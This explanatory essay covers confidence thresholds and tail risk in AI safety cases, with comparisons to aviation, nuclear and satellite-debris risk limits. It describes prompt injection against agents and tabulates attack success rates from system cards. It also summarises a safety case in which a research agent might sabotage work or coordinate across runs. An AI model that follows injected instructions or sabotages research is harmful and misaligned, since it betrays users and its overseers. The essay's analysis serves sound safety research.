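# Confidence thresholds in safety arguments and the tail risk they leave out

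## What a probabilistic safety claim says

A confidence threshold is the probability that an engineer attaches to the conclusion of a safety argument. It usually takes the form 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is a small number. For example, an argument might conclude that a robot keeps clear of people, or that a chatbot gives no dangerous answer, "with probability at least 1 − δ". Statisticians and control engineers have long written such statements, and researchers now write them about AI systems. Tail risk is the danger from rare outcomes at the extreme end of a probability distribution, and the worst of those outcomes can fall within the δ that the threshold leaves out. Whether they do depends on what the probability refers to, which the phrase alone does not specify.

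In a hypothetical example, an AI assistant answers a billion (10⁹) queries a day, or 3.65 × 10¹¹ a year. A catastrophic failure is an answer that leads to mass deaths, such as working instructions for a pathogen that somebody then releases. The operator accepts at most a 1% chance per year of one or more such failures.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Probabilities of this kind often support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the method to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators stopped prescribing every measure and instead set goals, leaving operators to show how they met them. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted the method after their own disasters.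 Habli and colleagues concede that industries took up safety cases because the idea looked sensible, without robust evidence that it works.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results or audit records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. For the assistant, the claim might be that it never gives the public working pathogen instructions, and the evidence might be ten thousand hostile test prompts that failed to extract any. The safety case then needs an argument that those prompts resemble what real users will try. Some authors skip this step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published template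 in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument in between.

The top claim in a safety case is usually yes-or-no. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal for the most capable general-purpose models, treats "safe enough" and "does not pose unacceptable risk" as equivalent, and neither phrase includes a number. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) adds two conditions that safety engineers normally attach: the claim holds only in the environment they designed the system for, and it usually covers intended use but not adversarial use. Excluding adversarial use leaves a large gap for a public assistant, because someone who asks for help making a pathogen is not an intended user.

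### Frontier developers in late 2026

Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. OpenAI extended the idea to training on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard when new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

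*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes what OpenAI's guidelines require. The documentation covers alignment training, sandboxing, and live monitoring. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Any senior reviewer can veto the run alone. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. These are all procedural rules, and 卜 lists no maximum failure rate among them.

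In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment once the public has it. Readers can't tell from this grouping how often the safeguards may fail.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites an American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight-hour. Instead of numerical limits like this, frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards once a model reaches them. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines its risk thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable"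 someone to carry out a threat scenario. A developer can use such a threshold to decide when to act, but it doesn't measure how much risk remains afterward.

Standards bodies have not settled how much assurance frontier AI needs. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, observe that the standard for aircraft software can define how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, while frontier developers have to decide that for themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was still working towards best practice in October 2026. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) is not meant to mandate requirements, though its results could later inform formal standards. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that safety cases often use a "no worse than" baseline without setting a quantitative threshold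 or a budget for failures. An operator who commits to 1% a year has therefore gone beyond common practice.

Researchers disagree about whether such a commitment would help. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, because a safety case should change with the system from the start of development to its retirement. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) worries that nobody has a mature science of risk assessment for these models, so the cases will rest on unprincipled judgement while commercial pressure pushes towards approval. A number produced that way would be falsely precise. Still, a stated limit gives critics something definite to test the evidence against, unlike the word "acceptable".

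### One figure, three meanings

Suppose the operator announces that the assistant is "safe with probability 99%".

A claim of 99% safety may mean that 99 answers in 100 are free of the failure in question. At a billion queries a day, the remaining 1% comes to ten million failures daily. That might be tolerable for wrong dates or clumsy translations, but it would be absurd for catastrophes. Test results often take this form, and readers also need to check which queries the tester counted. A model that refuses 99% of harmful test prompts fails on 1% of them, but harmful prompts may be a tiny part of its real traffic.

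The 99% may instead describe a whole deployment, meaning a 99% chance that a full year passes without a catastrophic failure. This is exactly the operator's limit. If failures are independent, it requires a failure rate of about 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁴ per query, or one in 36 trillion. The failure rates allowed under the two readings of the announcement differ by a factor of more than 300 billion.

The figure may also describe the analyst's confidence in a bound. After testing the assistant, the analyst is 99% sure that its failure rate is no higher than some limit. The 99% is meaningless unless the analyst states that limit. An analyst who is 99% confident that the assistant fails on at most one query in a hundred has allowed for the same ten million failures a day. Being 99% confident that the rate is below 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁴ would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would still leave a 1% chance that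 the bound is wrong. If the true rate in that case is high enough to make a catastrophe likely, that 1% chance alone can use up the operator's whole allowance.

A reader can usually tell what "1 − δ" means in a paper by asking what would have to be repeated to observe the probability as a frequency. It might be queries, years of deployment, or studies like the analyst's.

### Chance and ignorance

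These readings involve two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in outcomes. A fair die lands on six one time in six, but we can't predict the next throw however much we study the die. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the die is fair, and more evidence can reduce it.

Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster expects sun tomorrow, which is already a claim about an uncertain future. If past forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster can add that this one deserves 95% confidence. That 95% describes the forecasting process and is separate from any probability stated in the forecast. Similarly, they write the belief that a deployed system will be safe as a function of the probability of safety stated in the claim and the confidence that the argument for the claim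 deserves, but they don't specify the form of the function. The analogy makes confidence in a safety case look easier to measure than it is, because a forecaster can score a long record of past forecasts and a frontier developer has no comparable record of past safety cases.

Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty can produce the same probability of catastrophe but call for different decisions. If the operator somehow knew that the assistant's failure rate was exactly 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁴, the chance of a catastrophe this year would be 1%, all of it aleatory. If instead the assistant had a 99% chance of being flawless and a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw that ordinary traffic would trigger within days, the chance of a catastrophe this year would again be 1%, but nearly all of it would be epistemic.

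After a year without incident, the operator with the known rate still faces a 1% risk the next year, while the operator who feared a hidden flaw can almost rule it out. More testing before release might expose the flaw but would not change the known rate. If ten operators run identical copies with the same traffic, the known rate gives about a 10% chance that at least one has a catastrophe in the year. With the possible hidden flaw, that chance stays at 1%, but if the flaw exists, all ten have a catastrophe.

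A developer has some choice about whether to put uncertainty in a safety claim itself or in the confidence placed in that claim. Barrett and colleagues contrast a strong claim, that the system poses no cyber risk, with a weaker one, that the probability of harm above a stated number of dollars or lives is no more than a stated percentage. People can have more confidence in the weaker claim. It is also more useful to the assistant's operator, because it includes a severity and a probability limit that can be compared with 1% a year.

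### Notation

Five symbols keep these quantities apart.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | failure rate | the true probability that one query leads to the failure | unknown |
| ε | rate limit | the largest failure rate per query that the safety case claims or allows | about 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁴, before any allowance for doubt |
| δ | doubt | the probability that the claim "p is at most ε" is wrong | for the analyst to state |
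| n | exposure | the number of queries over which failures can occur | 3.65 × 10¹¹ a year |
| R | total limit | the largest accepted probability of at least one failure over a stated period | 1% a year |

A complete claim about the assistant has the form "with confidence 1 − δ, p is at most ε", together with the exposure n that connects ε to R. Learning theorists commonly use ε and δ in this way. Much work on safe control uses δ differently. There, 1 − δ is often the probability that a system stays within its limits during operation, so δ is a limit on the failure rate rather than a measure of uncertainty about it. A reader who assumes that δ means the same thing in both fields will mistake a tolerated failure rate for a statement about evidence, or the reverse.

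The symbols have other uses too. In a case study of an AI system that helps score government tenders, Lee and colleagues write δ for an acceptance margin of 5% and α for a confidence level of 95%. The margin is meant to cap the difference in inconsistency between a human reviewer working with the AI and two humans working together. They report that difference as −0.2 percentage points in one place, but elsewhere they compare the margin with 2.8%, the inconsistency rate of the human–AI pair. These figures measure different things, but both are below 5%, so the conclusion is the same either way.

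### Where the tail drops out

A probabilistic safety claim can be true and still omit the outcomes that matter most. A tiny rate per query can hide a large total when there are hundreds of billions of queries. A claim that p is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ also puts no limit on p in the cases where the claim is wrong. Analysts can even remove the tail before they calculate anything, by cutting off part of the range of outcomes. The unique enablement framework covers only catastrophes that have an identifiable causal pathway and a threat scenario that can be simulated. This keeps effort on concrete dangers, but it treats a catastrophe that nobody has yet worked out how to simulate as if its probability were zero.

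A single comparison can contain all of these omissions. To illustrate statistical reasoning in a safety case, Lee and colleagues describe an organisation whose risk threshold for an AI system is 0.25. Testing and field data give the system an estimated risk score of 0.18. Because this score is below the threshold, the organisation considers the system acceptable for deployment.

A reader cannot tell what 0.18 measures. If it is the probability of a catastrophic failure in a year, it is 18 times what the assistant's operator accepts. If it is the probability of a failure per query, it means 180 million failures a day. It may equally be a point on an index that mixes likelihood with severity, in which case neither can be recovered from the score. The example also doesn't state how much evidence the score is based on. Nine failures in 50 tests and 1,800 in 10,000 both give 0.18, but the upper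 limit at 95% confidence is about 0.29 for the small sample, which is above the 0.25 threshold, and about 0.19 for the large one. The example also leaves out which outcomes the scorers considered, how bad the worst would be, and why the organisation chose that threshold.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Lee and colleagues give a pattern for decisions by threshold. It requires developers to declare in advance how they will combine their measurements, to carry the uncertainty through the calculation, to include worst-case analyses and to justify the threshold itself. The example of 0.18 against 0.25 includes none of these.

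## Choosing the unit of risk and counting exposure

Every failure rate is measured per unit of risk, which can be a query, a conversation, a user, a year or the whole time a system stays in service. Analysts have some freedom in choosing the unit, and a smaller one gives a lower rate. If 99.9999% of an assistant's answers are safe and it answers a billion queries a day, it still fails 1,000 times a day.

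### From one answer to a whole year

The figure of 1,000 is an expected count, the average number of failures over the exposure. With a failure rate p and an exposure n, it equals np. Here that is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ = 1,000 a day, or 365,000 a year.

With catastrophes, the operator mostly wants to know whether there will be any at all. That probability is the aggregate risk, and the easiest way to find it is to start with the chance that nothing goes wrong. One query passes without failure with probability 1 − p. If failures are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, all n queries pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

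aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. Raising this to the power n gives a simpler form:

aggregate risk ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The aggregate risk here depends only on the product np. A system that is a thousand times safer per query than another carries the same aggregate risk if it answers a thousand times as many queries. When np is far below 1, the aggregate risk is almost equal to np. The risk reaches 63% when np is 1 and 95% when np is 3.

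| Failure rate per query (p) | Expected failures a year (np) | Aggregate risk over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 365,000 | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 365 | almost 100% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.365 | 31% |
| 10⁻¹³ | 0.0365 | 3.6% |
| 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.01 | 1% |

One in a billion, the limit that aviation regulators apply per flight-hour, would give the assistant about one catastrophe a day.

If queries have different failure rates, p is their average, and both formulas still work. A request for a bread recipe carries almost no risk, while a few questions about pathogens may carry nearly all of it. The average can be used to count failures but not to predict where they will occur.

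If the unit is extremely small, rounding can make the calculated risk zero. Suppose an analyst works per token, the word fragment that a language model produces at each step. At a thousand tokens per answer, the operator's limit becomes 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁷ per token. Standard double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 minus that number to exactly 1, so a spreadsheet that uses the first formula gives an aggregate risk of zero for any number of tokens. The exponential form avoids this problem if the software evaluates it from np.

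### One assistant, several percentages

Suppose the assistant has 100 million users and each sends ten queries a day in a single conversation. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per query, the operator could truthfully report that 99.9999% of answers are free of failure, that 99.999% of conversations are, that 99.64% of users see no failure over a year, or that the whole deployment has practically no chance of getting through the year without one.

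A per-conversation figure counts a brief exchange and a 200-query session equally, although the long session has far more chances to go wrong. A per-user figure is misleading for the assistant's worst failure, because most victims of a released pathogen would never have used the assistant. An annual figure doesn't show how risk accumulates over the years, and a 1% risk every year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade. The whole deployment is the most complete unit, but using it requires forecasting how long the system will run and how much traffic it will get.

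OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) uses two of these units, estimating how many users and how many messages show signs of a crisis.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

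The shares of users are three to seven times the shares of messages, partly because a single message can be enough to count a user. The definitions also differ slightly. For suicide, the user share covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message share includes implicit signs. The Decoder calculated in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that, with about 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The categories overlap, so adding these numbers would count some people twice.

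Units are easy to mix up. The heise online article *ChatGPT* gave the 0.15% as a share of conversations, then multiplied it by 800 million users to get 1.2 million conversations. Even a correct count of messages can miss people at risk, because signs of risk may be "spread across messages" that look ordinary one at a time, as OpenAI acknowledged in a 2026 follow-up.

These shares include all users in distress, whether ChatGPT answered them well or badly, so they aren't failure rates. OpenAI also tested the answers, using automated grading, and found that the new model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. It had picked those conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Multiplying the other 9% by 1.2 million people therefore wouldn't give a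 valid count of weekly failures. For real traffic, OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in responses that fell short, compared with the August version of the model, but it's impossible to calculate the number of failures from that reduction without the starting rate.

### A limit for each satellite

Regulators of space debris chose the single spacecraft as their unit of risk before anyone was launching satellites by the thousand. A US government guideline from 2001 requires that when a spacecraft falls back to Earth, the risk of a casualty on the ground be less than 1 in 10,000. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites, applies this limit to each spacecraft separately. According to *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), a report to Congress from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, that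 approach "does not account for cumulative risk". A fleet that disposed of 2,000 satellites a year, each just inside the limit, would be expected to cause 0.2 casualties a year, with an 18% annual chance of at least one.

The FAA put the expected count for all falling space debris in 2021 at 0.072 casualties on the ground, which it read as about a 7% chance of at least one. For 2035, it expects 0.6 casualties a year from 12 planned constellations, or large fleets of satellites, if they reach full size and debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites survives re-entry. At this level, the expected count is no longer close to the probability of at least one casualty, which is about 45% if casualties are independent.

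The same report gives the 2021 risk to any single person as 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 13 billion. Spreading 0.072 casualties evenly over the world's population would give about one in 110 billion, so the individual figure may apply to people in more exposed places. The FAA considers individual risk the better measure for events this rare, and it probably is for somebody wondering whether to worry about falling satellites. But a regulator deciding how many satellites to license needs the collective figure, because each person's risk can stay negligible while a casualty somewhere becomes likely.

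SpaceX rejected the estimate in a letter, quoted by Geo News (2023), that called the work "a deeply flawed analysis" and insisted that Starlink satellites "fully demise", meaning that they burn up completely. The FAA told reporters that it was reviewing the letter, according to KTVZ. The FAA's report had already allowed for this possibility. Starlink launches account for more than 85% of the risk it predicts for 2035, and if no Starlink debris reaches the ground, the increase over current risk is minimal. The dispute is therefore about whether p is zero or merely small, since any p above zero means that the risk on the ground grows with the number of satellites.

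Companies also have an interest in the choice of unit. When the FCC asked for comments on its rules, operators that had large constellations or might build them preferred assessing risk per spacecraft, while commenters without such plans preferred assessing cumulative risk. Under the 2019 update to the government guideline, large constellations should limit their cumulative risk, but the FCC had set no collective limit as of the FAA's report. One practical obstacle is deciding how several operators would share an annual risk allowance. An AI company with enormous traffic has the same reason to prefer a rate per query.

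### Failures that arrive together

The formula for aggregate risk assumes independence, which is doubtful for an AI assistant because every user talks to a copy of the same model, with the same flaws.

Suppose the assistant has a less severe kind of failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹, which gives an expected 365 failures a year. If the failures are independent, about one happens each day, and almost every year has between 300 and 430. Suppose instead that they all come from one shared flaw. An event triggers this flaw once a decade on average, causing 3,650 failures each time before the operator can withdraw the model. The expected count is still 365 a year, but about nine years in ten have no failures. The operator of a model with this flaw has about a 60% chance of going five years in a row without a failure, and could easily mistake that record for proof of safety.

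The expected number of failures is still np under this kind of dependence. If each query scores 1 when it fails and 0 when it doesn't, its expected score is p, and the number of failures is the sum of the n scores. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even when the scores are dependent.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ doesn't apply when queries share a flaw, because it assumes that they fail independently. In the example, it gives an aggregate risk of almost 100% a year, but the true figure is about 10%. The aggregate risk can be as low as p, if all queries fail together or not at all, or as high as np, if no two queries ever both fail and np is below 1. Because the risk never exceeds np, an operator who doesn't know how failures are related can keep it to at most 1% a year by keeping np to at most 1%. For the assistant, this requires a failure rate of at most 2.74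 × 10⁻¹⁴ per query, barely stricter than the 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁴ allowed if failures are independent.

Dependence therefore tends to make failures rarer and larger. For example, the FAA expects 0.084 casualties aboard aircraft hit by debris in 2035, slightly more than the 0.072 it estimated on the ground in 2021. Yet the chance of such an aircraft accident that year is only 0.07%, a hundredth of the 7% chance of a casualty on the ground, because a single accident harms many passengers at once. The two aircraft figures imply about 120 casualties per accident.

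### Attacks that get many attempts

Deliberate attacks are another source of dependent failures. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping that the agent will follow them. One malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, as Anthropic points out in the July 2026 system card for its Claude Opus 5 model. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.)

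Some system cards give the attacker's success rate after one attempt and after several, which makes it possible to test the independence formula. The figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol below come from that card, and the coding result for the older Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Anthropic's card for that model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results at 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column shows the success rate we would expect if attempts were independent, calculated from the rate for a single attempt.

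| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

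Measured success is lower than predicted in every row, probably because some targets are more resistant than others. Suppose half of them resist every attempt and the other half give way to 2% of attempts. The average rate is then 1%, and the formula predicts 63% success after 100 attempts. The true figure is 43%, because half the attempts go to targets that never give way.

An attacker's success rate can vary widely between scenarios, as results for Opus 5 with extended thinking and no extra safeguards show. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and succeeded 0.56% of the time. Those successes fell in 13 scenarios, compared with about 27 expected if all were equally vulnerable. In tests where the model operated a computer through its screen, the attacker succeeded 0.54% of the time, but every success came in one of the 14 scenarios. The rate in that scenario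 was about 7.5%, so the 0.54% average doesn't describe any of them. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a subsequent system card, reports that later models resist such attacks better.

The assistant's operator would have to count hostile attempts as well as queries. If one query in a million came from a skilled attacker, the assistant would face 1,000 attempts a day, and a success rate of 0.2% would mean two successful attacks. An attacker who found the weak scenario would succeed much more often than average by returning to it. Published results often leave out the effect of repeated attempts. When VentureBeat compared four developers in spring 2026, only Anthropic reported how success rises with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta showed no such figures.

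### Settings where one failure is too many

Whether an expected count of ten is acceptable depends on how much damage one failure can do. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. He defines ρ (rho) as the most damage a single decision can do, and k as the number of decisions the system makes before its developer can retrain it on what happened. The setting is low-stakes when ρk, the most damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

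If the operator retrains the assistant daily, k is a billion. Each wrong date does so little harm that the total harm may still be tolerable. But a single answer containing pathogen instructions could cause more harm than is tolerable, and faster retraining wouldn't help because the damage would already be done.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) build a safety argument on this distinction in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They propose to train an AI research agent through debates between AI systems, with a human or a simulation of one as the judge. If several unproven assumptions hold, the training keeps the agent's errors below a fraction ε of its outputs. The agent works inside an offline datacentre, which its developers reset after each run. Sabotaging the research would take at least Z bad actions, so the developers compare Z with the number of bad actions they expect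 in a run.

Suppose a run contains 10,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and Z is 100. The expected number of bad actions is ten. If errors are independent, the chance of reaching 100 is negligible. If they are not, the agent could take no bad actions in nine runs out of ten and 100 in the tenth, with the same average. The chance of at least Z bad actions cannot exceed the expected number divided by Z, here 10%, because a higher chance would push the average above ten. This bound, known as Markov's inequality, holds whether or not errors are independent.

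Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as a hostile and competent system could do. They also worry that separate runs might not be independent, because runs of the same underlying system might coordinate without exchanging messages. Resetting the datacentre would not prevent that, and bad actions could then build up over many runs. The relevant exposure would be the whole series of runs, with a much larger n and the same Z.

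When Z is 1, as with the assistant's pathogen answer, a single failure is enough and the ceiling np/Z becomes np. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in such high-stakes settings, where a bound on the fraction of errors is too weak and retraining comes too late.

Low-stakes settings can still go badly wrong. Christiano warns that a situation may deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. This is also possible under the mathematics of the debate proposal. Over T decisions, the loss from slow adaptation grows only with the square root of T, but any error rate that remains after training adds a loss proportional to T, so the total loss from small errors keeps growing for as long as the system runs.

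California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, mostly excludes harm added up across separate incidents from its definition of catastrophic risk. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". That incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If an unsupervised model stole $5,000 from each of 300,000 people, the total loss would be $1.5 billion, but if each theft were a separate incident, none would come near the threshold.

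This wording is defensible because a sudden catastrophe leaves no time for the corrections that smaller harms allow. But the law's definitions don't include "incident". If all 300,000 thefts came from one flaw in one model, a prosecutor could argue that they were a single incident, and the developer could argue that each theft was a separate one. The law's reporting rules are broader, and require a developer to report any loss of control that causes even one death or bodily injury. From January 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries of the incidents it reviews, but thefts that injure nobody could still go uncounted.

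## Setting the total risk limit

Nothing so far justifies the operator's choice of 1% a year. A total limit depends on which harm the operator counts and how often people would tolerate it, which regulators often judge by comparison with existing dangers. Suppose the world suffers two pandemics a century on the scale of 1918 or Covid-19, a background rate of 2% a year. The operator's 1% limit would let it raise that rate by half. If it may add only a tenth, R is 0.2% a year, and if it may add only a thousandth, R is 0.002%. American nuclear regulators used a thousandth in one of their safety goals, which says that a plant's accidents should add no more than that fraction to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death.

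The last step is to divide R by the exposure n. A limit of 1% gives an ε of about 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁴ per query, and a limit of 0.002% gives about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that about 10% of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems rather than causes such as pilot error. They concluded that systems should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

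Nobody could check that total without analysing every system on the aircraft together, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share. A failure condition is the effect of one or more faults on the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. The whole derivation fits on one line:

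10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a former association of European regulators, repeated this reasoning in *System Design and Analysis* and admitted that they had assumed the figure of 100 "arbitrarily". An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended total risk.

The accident rate at the start of the calculation is uncertain too. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, systems had been causing four accidents per ten million hours, so a target of one was a fourfold improvement. In the JAA's version, systems had been causing one accident per ten million hours, and the target only required new designs to be no worse. Both versions lead to a limit of 10⁻⁹, a round number that regulators could defend and that small differences in the data would not have changed.

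People who quote the limit often forget what it covers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) equates it with one catastrophic event every 114,155 aircraft-years. That is correct for a single failure condition on an aircraft that flies continuously. If the aircraft has a hundred conditions, each at the limit, the interval falls to about 1,142 years of continuous flight.

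The difference matters over the life of a fleet. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours before they retire, 60 million hours in all. One failure condition at the limit has a 6% chance of occurring in that time, which roughly fits the FAA's description of such a condition as one "not anticipated to occur" during the life of the whole type. A hundred conditions at the limit would cause six accidents on average.

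The FAA does not let manufacturers rely on a calculated probability alone. With narrow exceptions, no single fault may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the fault is. Meeting the 10⁻⁹ limit in a calculation is also not enough if experience shows that the condition can occur. The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and it accepts results up to three times the limit as close enough. It has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under both the numbers and the engineering rules have been acceptably safe. That record doesn't show how much the numbers contributed.

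The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ is hard to apply to the assistant for two reasons. First, the FAA treats any failure that kills two or more people as a catastrophe, so the same limit applies whether a failure kills two people or five hundred. Second, the assistant is software, which the JAA excluded from the calculation because engineers cannot assess how many errors remain in a program or of what kind. They rely instead on standards for how developers write and check the code.

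### Nuclear plants and industrial equipment

British nuclear regulators use two levels for each risk. In the 2026 consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation calls the upper one the basic safety level and treats any risk above it as unacceptable. Below the lower one, the regulatory focus level, inspectors stop seeking improvements, provided the risk estimate is credible. For one person's risk of death from radiation accidents, the levels are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ a year. For accidents at a site that kill 100 people or more, they are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ a year.

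Both measures are necessary, as they are for falling satellites. Suppose the assistant has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would kill 500,000 people, with the risk spread evenly over a world population of eight billion. Each person's risk of dying from it is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ a year, low enough that ONR's inspectors would take no action on it. But a 1% annual chance of an accident that kills at least 100 people is a thousand times ONR's upper level for such accidents.

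American nuclear regulators often use goals for events that come before any deaths. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document gives a subsidiary goal of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for damage to the reactor core. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, cites an objective of 10⁻⁵ a year for a large early release, meaning an escape of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby. EPRI finds significant margins between these objectives and the health goals behind them. Engineers can therefore check the figure that is easier to work with and still have reason to believe the plant meets the goal for deaths.

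Factories and refineries set limits for individual pieces of safety equipment. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. For equipment that acts rarely, such as a valve that opens when pressure gets too high, the limit is the probability that it fails when the plant needs it. Level 1 allows a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and level 4 allows between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. For equipment that works continuously or acts often, the limit is the number of dangerous failures per hour, which ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for level 1 and from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ for level 4.

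Engineers choose the level by working backwards from tolerable harm. If a plant can tolerate 10⁻⁵ explosions a year, and pressure rises dangerously once in 20 years, the valve may fail on no more than 1 in 5,000 of those occasions, which calls for level 3. The same calculation sets a far stricter limit for the assistant. If it faced the 1,000 skilled attacks a day imagined earlier, and every success led to a catastrophe, its safeguards could fail on no more than about 1 attack in 36 million.

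| Field | What the limit covers | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | one catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ | flight hour |
| Aviation, original British target | all catastrophic failure conditions | 10⁻⁷ | flight hour |
| UK nuclear, upper level | accidents that kill 100 or more | 10⁻⁵ | site per year |
| US nuclear | damage to the reactor core | 10⁻⁴ | reactor per year |
| Industry, level 4 | dangerous failure of one continuous safety function | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | hour |
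| The assistant | any catastrophe | 10⁻² | whole deployment per year |

The assistant's limit looks very strict per query but rather lax in any other unit. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, 1% is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the weakest industrial band. A hundred reactors, each at the American goal, would together also have about a 1% chance of core damage in a year, but most core damage would not kill as many people as a pandemic. If the operator adopted ONR's upper level for accidents with 100 deaths, ε would fall to 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ per query, which leaves open whether any test could show a rate that low.

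### Numbers for frontier AI

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The commitments let them define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, or other factors. A month later, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies appeared to have no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. A company that releases a model might be accepting, say, a 0.01% increase in the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon, even if it has never written the figure down.

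Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance guards against motivated reasoning, because a company that has already spent heavily on a model will be tempted to judge its risk acceptable, however high it is. Numerical limits also let a company spend its safety budget consistently across hazards, and they don't commit it to particular safeguards before anyone knows which work best.

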